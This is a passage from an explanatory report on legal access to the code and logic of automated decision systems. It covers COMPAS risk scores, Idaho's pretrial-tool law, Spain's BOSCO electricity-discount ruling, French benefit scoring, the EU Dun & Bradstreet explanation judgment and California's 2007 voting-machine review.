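| Of these, reoffend | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, reoffend | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
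| Wrongly rated high, among people who do not reoffend | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among people who reoffend | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

The vendor of this score could correctly say that a high rating means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both groups, and a critic could correctly reply that people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no score can equalise all these figures. Reading the source code would not settle which of them matters most, because that is a question about fairness.

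Other outside tests examined how well COMPAS predicts reoffending. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. New York's study was favourable. Abrahamson cited a 2014 paper by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, which found that a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. This suggests that the part of the formula withheld as a trade secret added little predictive value.

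Testing of this kind requires outcomes to compare with the scores. It would have been much less useful to the Houston teachers, because no independent record exists of how effective each teacher was. It also describes groups, so Loomis could not learn from ProPublica's figures whether his own score was right or how COMPAS had used his sex. To answer those questions, an expert needs the formula, or at least a working copy of the program to test by changing one answer at a time. But someone with only the code would have struggled to discover the racial difference in errors, because it depends on who the defendants are and what they later do.

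### Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools

Greg Chaney, a Republican member of the Idaho House of Representatives, wanted people to have both kinds of evidence. He had read Wexler's article on trade secrets, and Idaho was considering replacing its constitutional right to bail with a system based on risk scores. *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Chaney, 2019) says that his bill originally required proof that a tool was free of bias before any court used it. The tools' users opposed this most strongly, and all but admitted that no tool could pass. Chaney dropped the requirement but kept the transparency provisions, hoping that researchers could then measure the bias.

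The bill passed the House by 66 votes to 2 and the Senate by 33 to 0. It took effect on 1 July 2019, and EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) called it the first state law of its kind. The text is still in the current *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026) and has three main parts:

- Everything the builder used "to build or validate" the tool must be "open to public inspection, auditing, and testing", along with continuing records of its use and validation.
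- If a court has considered a tool, or an expert witness has relied on one, a party to the criminal case may review "all calculations and data" behind the defendant's own score.
- No builder or user "may assert trade secret or other intellectual property protections" to block discovery of the building and validation materials, in a criminal or civil case.

The second part would have given Rodríguez what he needed if his case had been about bail in Idaho. The Idaho Legislature's *Section 19-1910 Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) applies only to tools that inform recommendations on bail or release before trial, so it does not cover sentencing, parole, forensic software or the state's own Medicaid budgets. It does not mention source code by name, although code is hard to exclude from "all documents, data, records, and information" that a builder used.

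John Arnold, whose foundation developed the widely used Public Safety Assessment, supported the bill, although Chaney had expected the tools' owners to fight it. Arnold predicted that private companies might leave the market if they could not protect their intellectual property, and said that philanthropy should pay for open tools. A foundation can accept losing that protection more easily than a company that depends on licence fees, so his support is weak evidence of how a commercial vendor would respond.

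There is little evidence of what the law has changed. In November 2024 the Idaho Supreme Court ordered that, from January 2025, the state's courts could consider only pretrial tools it had approved. It chose the Public Safety Assessment and a tool from Virginia, citing their national validation. Courts may keep using them only if they are validated locally within five years and every five years after that. The order does not mention the 2019 law or any inspection under it. It does require local testing, which Wisconsin had not completed for COMPAS when it let judges use the scores. But Idaho's courts may rely on both tools for up to five years before the first results are due.

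Congress has not followed Idaho's example for forensic software. The two Justice in Forensic Algorithms bills, which contained Wexler's proposal, did not become law.

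## Government code under transparency law: Spain's BOSCO ruling and France's 2016 act

Spain's government refused to release to the public the code of BOSCO, a program that determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Like New York's medical examiner, it cited computer security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to give the code to Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions. Civio had made a freedom-of-information request, which anyone in Spain can do without giving a reason. It was not appealing on behalf of anyone who had been refused a discount.

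### How BOSCO decides

The Tribunal Supremo's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes the discount and the program. The discount is for "vulnerable consumers". Most qualify because their income is below a limit that depends on household size and can rise for circumstances such as disability or gender-based violence. Some groups, including large families and people on the minimum state pension, qualify whatever their income. The discount is 35 percent of the energy charge, or 50 percent for "severely vulnerable" consumers, who must meet a lower income limit.

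People apply for the discount through their electricity supplier. The supplier enters the details of the applicant and the household into BOSCO, which runs on the ministry's website and connects to other government databases. BOSCO then shows a green or a red flag, which the supplier has to follow. The supplier never sees the income or disability records behind the result, which protects the applicant's privacy but leaves the supplier unable to explain a refusal. BOSCO shows a reason only when it could not complete the check. Applicants who disagree can complain to the consumer authorities, but without knowing which requirement led to the refusal.

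The government described BOSCO as a tool that suppliers consult, but Spain's data protection agency concluded in November 2024 that the program itself decides whether an applicant meets the requirements.

### What Civio learned before it had any code

Civio began reporting on the discount in 2017, when new eligibility rules came in, and later built a simplified application tool with Spain's markets regulator. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) put the number of recipients at 1.1 million, out of 5.5 million people who might have qualified. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated application process, faults in BOSCO and the lack of information about refusals. The totals cannot show how much each contributed, and many eligible people may never have applied.

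On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests checking the program against that specification, the source code then in use, and any other document explaining how the program worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that reviews such refusals. In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code.

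The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which set out what the program did and how, and a set of test cases, which listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program should respond to each. Someone who knows the eligibility rules can check documents like these against them without being able to read code. Civio had already taken dozens of calls from people who said BOSCO had wrongly turned them down, and it concluded from the documents that the software was rejecting eligible applicants. It later told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a consent the rules did not require.

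The second error shows how a small departure from the rules could deprive someone of the discount. Under the ministerial order that governs applications, every household member over 14 must normally consent to the check, and the supplier cannot process an application without that consent. But large families get the basic discount whatever their income, so the order requires the check only if they want the higher one. If BOSCO required consent from all of them, a couple with three children could lose the 35 percent discount because their sixteen-year-old had not signed a consent form that the order did not require.

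The first court to hear the case called the allegations of error unfounded. The judge said that BOSCO was not refusing an application when it lacked the data to reach a result, because the applicant could supply documents. However, the ministerial order, as the Supreme Court later quoted it, requires suppliers to reject the application in that situation and pass on the reason. Civio also says it worked with the government to fix some of the faults, which suggests that officials accepted at least part of the criticism. The Supreme Court mentioned the alleged errors but did not decide whether they were real.

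### The lower courts' refusals

Civio went to court in June 2019. A central administrative court ruled against it in December 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears appeals in such cases, did the same in April 2024.

The government argued that nobody needed the code to check a decision. The eligibility rules were in a published regulation, and a rejected applicant could challenge the refusal by proving that they met those rules, without having to prove that BOSCO had malfunctioned. The first court added that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. Both courts accepted that copyright protected the code and that releasing it would be dangerous.

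Civio had also asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that decided who qualified. The first court refused to consider this because Civio had raised it too late. At the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, Civio narrowed the fallback further, to the lines that made the decision. The judges granted the full request, so they did not need to rule on the fallback.

By then the Transparency Council had changed its mind about access to public algorithms. It withdrew from the appeal, leaving only the government to defend the council's 2019 decision.

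### The answer on copyright

Spanish copyright law does not cover legislation or official decisions. Civio had argued that BOSCO was excluded too, because it translated the eligibility rules into code and applied them. The Supreme Court instead classed BOSCO as an ordinary computer program, which copyright protects. Civio had conceded the point at the hearing.

Spain's 2013 transparency law lists intellectual property among the interests that can limit access, but it requires the limit to be justified and proportionate in each case. A public body therefore has to identify the harm that disclosure would do, and a court has to weigh that harm against the interest in disclosure. In BOSCO, the court held that the mere risk of unauthorized use of the code was not enough to block access.

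The court also considered the purpose of copyright, which is to give creators a temporary monopoly so that they can recover their investment and have a reason to create more. That purpose carried little weight here because the state had written BOSCO to comply with electricity law and was not selling it.

The court valued access highly for several reasons. The discount protects people who might otherwise struggle to pay for electricity. BOSCO refuses applications without explanation, and because it is automatic, one mistake can affect every applicant in the same position. No independent authority checked that programs of this kind worked properly. The judges concluded that a functional description could not replace the code, because only the code would let Civio verify in detail that the instructions matched the regulation.

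That conclusion is easier to defend for BOSCO than for most of the programs in the American cases. BOSCO is supposed to apply a published regulation, so a reviewer can check the code against it clause by clause, whereas no official text determines the right likelihood ratio for TrueAllele. Civio could already make part of this comparison using the functional analysis, but that document describes what the developers intended, and the program may do something else. Even reading the code would not reveal a wrong income figure in a database that BOSCO consults.

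The court suggested conditions of access to reduce the risk to the government's copyright. The ministry could forbid Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, warn it of its liability, have it sign an undertaking, or impose a duty of confidentiality. These conditions resemble the terms of an American protective order, but the final order simply requires the government to provide the code.

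Confidentiality terms could stop Civio from sharing what it found, as they stopped Nathaniel Adams in New York. Civio wants to show the public how a benefit works, so the terms would need to let it publish its findings in enough detail for others to check them, even if it could not publish the whole program.

### The answer on security

An official in charge of the ministry's computer systems had given evidence that, if the code became known, an attacker could search it for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a weakness that the defenders have not yet discovered. The attacker might then read or alter the records of people applying for the discount, which show who has a disability and who is a victim of terrorism or gender-based violence. The attacker might also reach other government databases, and the staff would probably not notice.

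The National Cryptologic Centre, a Spanish government cybersecurity body, supported this view. It wrote that disclosing source code objectively increases the severity of the vulnerabilities in any application, and that the danger is greater if the application handles sensitive government information.

The appeal was limited to points of law, so the Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that a risk existed. It could decide whether the risk justified secrecy, and it found that the Audiencia Nacional had never weighed the risk against any competing interest. According to the centre's evidence, disclosure increases the risk for any application. The court reasoned that an agency could then make the same objection to every request for source code, and the right of access would have no practical effect. The transparency law does not give public security absolute priority.

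The judges weighed the competing interests themselves and found that the government had not described the risk specifically enough. The code contained no personal data, so any harm to applicants would require a further, illegal step. BOSCO also performed only one narrow task. The government's lawyers had called it merely auxiliary to argue that it decided nothing, but that description also made the threat to public security look smaller. The court set this limited risk against the interest in checking that the state was applying its own rules correctly to people who needed help.

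The court also thought that openness could improve security. Developers who expect outsiders to read their code have more reason to be careful, and independent reviewers may find weaknesses early enough for the agency to fix them. The judges cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example. The government had published its code even though the app dealt with infections.

The court's answer to the security objection is the less convincing part of the judgment. European data protection authorities had recommended open code for contact-tracing apps in April 2020, whereas the officials responsible for BOSCO regarded secrecy as one of its protections. Code written on the assumption that it would stay secret may be riskier to publish. Outside readers also do not always find the weaknesses, as the Heartbleed bug showed. And the benefit depends on many people reading the code, which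 the court's suggested confidentiality terms would prevent. Those terms would answer the security objection more directly, since an attacker would first have to get the code from Civio, but the court proposed them only to protect copyright.

The main argument holds whether or not openness makes BOSCO safer. The government relied on a general statement about software and did not show what was special about this program. The court accepted that confidentiality should prevail where the specific circumstances call for it, and in another case an agency might be able to point to a particular weakness that it could not quickly repair. That agency would still have to explain why it could not release the rest of the code, because Spanish law requires partial access where a limit affects only part of the information.

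The judgment therefore establishes that transparency "may require" access to source code on some occasions, especially where an automated system decides on social rights, but it does not create a right to the code of every public program. The court also noted that Civio acts as a public watchdog, a role that the European Court of Human Rights considers when it decides whether a refusal of information violates freedom of expression. Spanish law does not reserve access for watchdogs, but a requester's purpose can count when the competing interests are weighed, so a private individual with no public purpose might have a weaker claim than Civio did.

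### Code that the state does not own

The court relied on the state's ownership of BOSCO when it discounted the copyright objection. The judgment leaves open how to weigh access against the interests of a company that licenses a program to several public bodies. Such a company has an investment to recover and competitors who might copy its work. Spanish law also lists economic and commercial interests as a separate ground for limiting access, which the court did not have to consider.

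Much of the reasoning would also apply to software that an agency buys from a vendor. A person refused without explanation by a vendor's program is no better off than one refused by BOSCO, and a duty of confidentiality can protect a company's code as well as it protects a ministry's. Spain's definition of public information also covers material that an agency has acquired, so a purchased program is not automatically excluded.

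The greater obstacle may be that the agency has no code to release. Under a law like Spain's, a request for the code behind Houston's teacher ratings would have failed because the school district did not have it. Public bodies can avoid this by requiring access to the code in their contracts, which Idaho did not do for its assessment manual.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, was stricter in two 2019 rulings about software that assigned teachers to schools. It held that people must be able to know fully how an algorithm reaches an administrative decision. It also held that suppliers cannot rely on confidentiality, because they accept the need for transparency when they provide tools for exercising public power.

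### A judgment without the code

Civio still had no source code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment in its favor, according to its management report for that year. Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the case files it has made public, which include the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but not the source code. The errors Civio reported in 2019 therefore remain the main evidence of what was wrong with BOSCO. It identified them from documents that the Transparency Council had ordered the ministry to release within ten working days.

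Slow compliance is common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A requester who wins may therefore have to go back to court to get the information. The figures leave out rulings that were obeyed, so they don't show how often public bodies comply.

The program has presumably changed during the delay. In 2018 Civio asked for the version then in use, but the eligible groups now include people who receive Spain's minimum living income, a benefit created in 2020. The court's order does not specify which version the ministry must provide. The current code would help Civio check how BOSCO treats people today, but Civio would need the 2018 version to find out why BOSCO refused someone that year.

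### France's Digital Republic Act

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 added source code to the list of administrative documents that people can request from public bodies, so a French agency cannot argue, as the Spanish ministry did at first, that a program is not public information. The act also requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them and, if they ask, to explain its main rules. BOSCO's applicants had no such explanation, though EU data protection law separately gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

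The French right has exceptions similar to the objections raised in the BOSCO case. An agency can refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, the security of government information systems or the detection of offences. Business secrets and copyright held by third parties can also limit access. The statute establishes that the right covers code, but agencies and courts can still dispute what harm releasing it would cause.

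France's national family-benefits fund, known as CNAF, gives households risk scores and uses them to choose whose benefits to investigate. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the source code for versions of the scoring software used between 2010 and 2018, and published its analysis in November 2023. The fund withheld the version then in use, arguing that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

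The released code included the formula's weight for each factor, so the group could calculate scores for imaginary households and see how changing one circumstance affected the score. The score was higher for people who had a low income, were unemployed, received the minimum-income benefit, lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, or worked while receiving a disability allowance.

CNAF replied that the score was meant to find incorrect payments, which are more common among people with complicated or changing circumstances, and that staff made the final decision after checking the file. This may well be true, but poorer households still face more investigations, even when they have done nothing wrong. The code could show which circumstances made an investigation more likely, but deciding whether the extra errors found justified the burden on these households would also require the results of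 the investigations.

In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the fund from using the score, which they argued was discriminatory. They had been able to study the old formulas in detail, but the fund had not released the newer one they were challenging.

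## Explanation in place of the algorithm: the EU's Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment

EU data protection law requires private companies, as well as public bodies, to explain certain automated decisions to the people affected. This gives people less than La Quadrature du Net got in France or Civio won in Spain, because they never see the program. In February 2025 the EU's highest court decided how much a company must explain, and what it must do if it says the information is a trade secret.

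### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22) began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had concluded that she was not creditworthy.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it had given certain social and demographic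 data equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK still could not understand how the agency had arrived at her score, and that the agency should at the very least have given proper reasons for withholding more.

That decision became final, but it did not specify what the agency had to disclose, and the agency disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which then had to determine exactly what the agency was required to disclose.

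The Vienna court had reason to doubt what the agency had told CK. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the score the agency sent her showed excellent creditworthiness, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
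- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, for example an age band.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have revealed other people's data. In February 2022 the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required so much detail, and whether a company could show its secrets only to a regulator or judge.

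### How the judges reached a right to explanation

The Court of Justice waited until it had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In December 2023 it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that only the phone operator had made a decision.

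The GDPR generally prohibits letting a computer alone make decisions that significantly affect someone. It allows this if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The judges reasoned from these rights that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the "logic involved" must include the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to that person's data. Scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in a well-known 2017 article that it did not. The court has now settled the question for decisions of this kind.

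The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

They also dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If the agency had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she was entitled to see the one the operator received. The agency would also have to explain how it had produced that profile and why the two differed.

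The judges ruled that a company that thinks the information it owes contains a trade secret, or other people's data, must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a national law cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

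### Where the court departed from its adviser

Before the judges decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) proposed an answer as Advocate General, an independent officer of the court. They followed him on the right to explanation, the private weighing of trade secrets and the Austrian rule, but left out his strictest requirement, that CK receive enough information to verify that it was accurate and that the method led to the result. They said only that she could check her personal data, under the separate right to see it. This would help her find a wrong address, but not a false account of how the agency had used her data.

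Richard de la Tour also wanted explanations to include the weight of each criterion. The judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the person must understand how the company used the data, but press releases are not binding.

He concluded that the GDPR does not require companies to disclose algorithms, because people without technical training cannot understand them. The judges differed slightly, holding that disclosing one is not enough. Both positions assume CK would read the formula alone. The defendants in the American DNA cases could not read source code either, but they gave it to experts.

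### A worked example of a sufficient explanation

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 600 points, then adds or subtracts points for age, time at the current address and unpaid bills. A phone company accepts only customers who score at least 600. One applicant is 24 (plus 10 points), has lived at her address for eight months (plus 20) and has an unpaid bill on record (minus 60). She scores 570, and the company refuses her.

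The agency could tell her which three facts it used and how each one affected her score, then show her what would have happened if one of them had been different:

| Change in her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 570 | Refused |
| Age 35 instead of 24 | 585 | Refused |
| Two years at the address instead of eight months | 620 | Accepted |
| No unpaid bill | 630 | Accepted |

If the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, she now knows that correcting the record would get her the contract. Glenn Rodríguez needed an explanation like this for his COMPAS score in New York.

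The table also reveals part of the formula, since it shows that an unpaid bill lowers the score by 60 points. A competitor who collected enough of these letters could reconstruct a scoring rule this simple. Conflicts with trade secrecy may be more common than Richard de la Tour expected. He thought they would be rare because companies would not have to disclose their algorithms, but an explanation precise enough to be useful can reveal what the company wants to hide.

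A more complex model is harder to explain in this way, because the effect of one fact may depend on the others. Removing the bill might add 60 points for this applicant but only 10 for her neighbour. A table of single changes would then be accurate for her but would not show what happens if two facts change together. It would also not show whether people who have recently moved are really less likely to pay their bills.

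### Checking that an explanation is true

CK had grounds for suspicion because the score she received did not fit the refusal. If an agency gave her a false explanation that fitted the result, such as an unpaid bill when the program had relied on her postcode, she would probably never find out, because she could not run the program again to check. An explanation can also be false without anyone intending it, as when New York's DNA laboratory described its software without mentioning the hidden function.

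The Vienna court's expert had tried to solve this problem with the list of other people's scores. If the agency's stated rule also produced those scores, CK would have good reason to believe it. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert wanted at least 25 named, comparable cases. Richard de la Tour thought companies had no general duty to hand over other people's data, but that anonymised examples could help people understand their own results. Such examples are weaker evidence if the company chooses them, because it can leave out those that do not fit its stated rule.

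People can also collect their own examples. The Austrian privacy group noyb gathered more than 28,000 scores that the credit agency CRIF had given to 2,400 people. noyb's *CRIF case shows* describes a project with a professor of financial mathematics to test how good the scores are by comparing them with those people's actual finances. A large enough collection could also be used to test an agency's explanation, if it included people who differed in only one of the facts the agency says matter.

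A regulator is in the best position to check whether an explanation is accurate. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to secrecy. An authority could run a customer's record through the scoring program, change one fact and see whether the new score matched the explanation.

The judgment does not require anyone to do this. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the regulator the information it would otherwise owe the customer, which does not normally include the formula. The regulator might therefore receive only a fuller version of the explanation, unless it used its own powers to ask for more.

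Private review also has the same weakness as in camera review in American courts. When the Vienna court referred the case, it pointed out that the person affected might be unable to check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice partly addressed this by allowing a judge who has weighed the interests to order full or partial disclosure to the other side. CK's expert might then see the formula, but CK would have no right to insist on it.

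The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed could help here, but the judgment does not require companies to build them in.

### The Austrian authority applies the judgment

The Court of Justice answers questions of law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. It is unclear what CK eventually received.

On 11 March 2025, within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies and told it to expect a high standard for explanations. A general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and an explanation had to address the individual's own case. Agencies that relied on trade secrecy might have to send the secret material to the authority, and those that failed to explain or cooperate could face fines.

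A complaint against KSV1870, another Austrian credit agency, showed what the authority would reject. In October 2023 a man applied through an agent for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him on credit grounds. According to his complaint, KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or above.

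He had apparently missed the limit by a few points, so knowing what had raised his score would have been very useful. KSV1870 sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde's decision of 25 September, *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), called this trivial because no other kind of effect is conceivable. KSV1870 also told him that payment problems count against people and property counts in their favour, which the authority thought anyone could guess. KSV1870 gave him a better score when it rechecked it by hand, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

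KSV1870 argued that its calculation method was a trade secret and that it only had to describe the underlying principle. The authority gave it and the supplier four weeks to tell him:

- which of his personal data went into the score, and by what mathematical and statistical principles
- how important each item was and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect his chances of getting or keeping a contract.

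The second requirement is close to the weighting Richard de la Tour had recommended, so the authority read the judgment more generously than its wording requires.

The authority accepted that the supplier could use automated checks. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority estimated that reviewing them by hand would take about eighteen full-time employees. The supplier still had to explain its decision, even though it had bought the score from KSV1870 and referred the customer to the agency for details. KSV1870 could not rely on the same exception because it had no contract with the customer, and the authority barred it from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. The authority's decision was not yet final, and noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) predicted that the companies would appeal.

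Courts took a similar approach to the content of explanations. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court told KSV1870 in August 2025 to explain the procedures it had actually applied. A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 percent.

### Proving that there was a decision

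On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited who can demand an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and a lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score because companies of this kind could use it to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned that ruling, holding that the right applies only if a particular decision rested substantially on the score and significantly affected the man. The lower court had not established any such decision.

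A Munich appeals court had reached a similar view in July 2025. It found no basis for stopping a credit agency from scoring someone who had not shown that a decision depended on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

This makes the right harder to use. A shopper who is not offered payment by invoice may never learn that a score was the reason, and the company that knows has little incentive to say so. Companies can also try to avoid the duty by treating the score as one factor among several, as Houston's school district said it did with its teacher ratings. CRIF has told its business customers that what they must tell people depends on whether the score is decisive in their decision.

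The Supreme Administrative Court restricted access to data in a second ruling on the same day. A man wanted the general economic statistics that a credit agency had used in his score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court did not consider them his personal data, because the same values could apply to many people. He could see his score but could not recalculate it without the statistics. The court did not decide whether the agency had to disclose the statistics as part of an explanation, so other claimants can still try that argument.

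### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. People can use the right when such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the act's original timetable, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026.

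Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a company could not avoid it just by having an employee approve each result. But the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it, so CK would have to ask the phone operator, which might know only her score.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR. A commentary on the Swiss legal site cdbf.ch suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help determine how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. Article 86 sets out no procedure for trade secret claims, so courts would also have to decide whether a company making such a claim must submit the secret for private review.

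## Inspection required in advance: voting machines, slot machines and trading algorithms

CK could ask for an explanation only after a phone operator had turned her away. A government that decides which products people may sell or use can refuse to approve a product until it gets the code. American states have done this with voting machines and slot machines. A federal regulator sought similar access to trading software and gave up after four and a half years.

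### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

California allows only voting systems that the Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, has approved. The Secretary must also review approved systems periodically to see whether they are "defective, obsolete, or otherwise unacceptable". Secretary of State Debra Bowen cited both powers in *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. When she took office in January 2007, she announced that she would review all the state's voting systems.

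She had only until 3 August 2007 to withdraw approval in time for California's presidential primary. The state had moved the primary forward to 5 February 2008, and a withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, as Government Technology explained. She hired the University of California to run the review, and work began on 31 May, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

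The review covered eight approved systems, but vendors did not submit four of them, and Election Systems & Software (ES&S) sent in its system for Los Angeles County too late. That left systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Forty-two researchers worked on them, according to Blaze, in *California voting systems code review now released*. The index of the review that the California Secretary of State keeps online shows how they divided the work:

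- Document reviewers, two or three for each system, read the design documents and the results of earlier federal and state tests.
- Source code reviewers, six or seven for each system, read the programs.
- "Red teams" attacked working equipment to see whether they could break its security.
- Another group checked whether voters with disabilities, or voters who needed another language, could use the machines.

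As with FST, reading the code and testing the system complemented each other. Reviewers could confirm a suspected flaw by attacking the system, and could tell from the code whether the cause was one careless line or the whole design.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers of Diebold's software concluded that its security controls could not guarantee a trustworthy election. They blamed serious design flaws, which had created specific weaknesses that an attacker could use to change a result. Hart's reviewers warned that many attacks on its system would be "extremely hard to detect and correct". The computer scientist Avi Rubin quoted both conclusions in *California source code study results* (2007) and wrote that they should end the use of these machines in public elections.

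According to one of the source code reports, quoted in Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007), a single skilled person with temporary access to one voting machine could spread malicious code to every machine in the polling places and to the county's election servers. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) describes office programs that configure the precinct machines and collect their data. If an infected machine can corrupt the office computer that collects its data, that computer can pass the infection to the other machines it configures.

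All three systems had already gone through the testing that California required for approval. The earlier testers had either missed these weaknesses or not considered them serious enough to keep the machines out of elections.

The vendors had a point when they called the attacks unrealistic, because the red teams had deliberately ignored any precautions that vendors, the state or counties might take to protect the machines. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) reported that all three systems could be compromised "under these conditions". The tests therefore did not measure how likely an attack was to succeed at a real polling place, with seals on the equipment and staff watching the room. Sequoia added, in a statement reproduced by the blogger robalini (2007), that nobody had ever successfully tampered with an electronic system in an actual election, and that the same could not be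 said of paper or lever machines.

Matt Blaze, one of the code reviewers, replied that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security mechanisms did not work properly, not because the teams had cheated. He expected the machines to be very hard to protect in real use (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). The finding about spreading code supports him, because if one compromised machine can infect a whole county, the precautions have to work at every polling place.

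Sequoia's record of clean elections is weaker evidence than it sounds, since successful attacks might have left little trace. The review could not settle whether past elections had been attacked either. Bowen had not asked the researchers to examine those elections or to look for malicious code already hidden in the software, according to notes of the public hearing in The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*.

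Bishop, who oversaw the red teams, said that lack of time was the study's major problem. It mattered less because the teams found serious flaws within the two months they had. If they had found nothing, two months of testing would have been too short to show that the systems had no serious flaws.

### What California published

Bowen released the red team reports in late July and held the hearing on 30 July, but the source code reports came out only on 2 August, the day before her decision. Members of the public who spoke at the hearing had not seen the source code reports. The document reviewers' reports were still unpublished on 11 September, when Gideon (2007), in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released*, asked what the state was hiding. The state has since published them.

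The state also had to avoid helping attackers. Each part of the review had a security plan, and David Wagner, who led the code reviewers, wrote a statement on protecting security-sensitive information. Voters can learn from the conclusions Rubin quoted what an attacker could achieve, but not how. A regulator can publish such findings and put the technical details in a confidential annex for officials and the vendor. This avoids much of the security risk that Spain's government raised over BOSCO, as well as the silence that a protective order imposed on Nathaniel Adams in New York. The public still has to trust that the annex supports the published conclusions.

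### Approval withdrawn and given back

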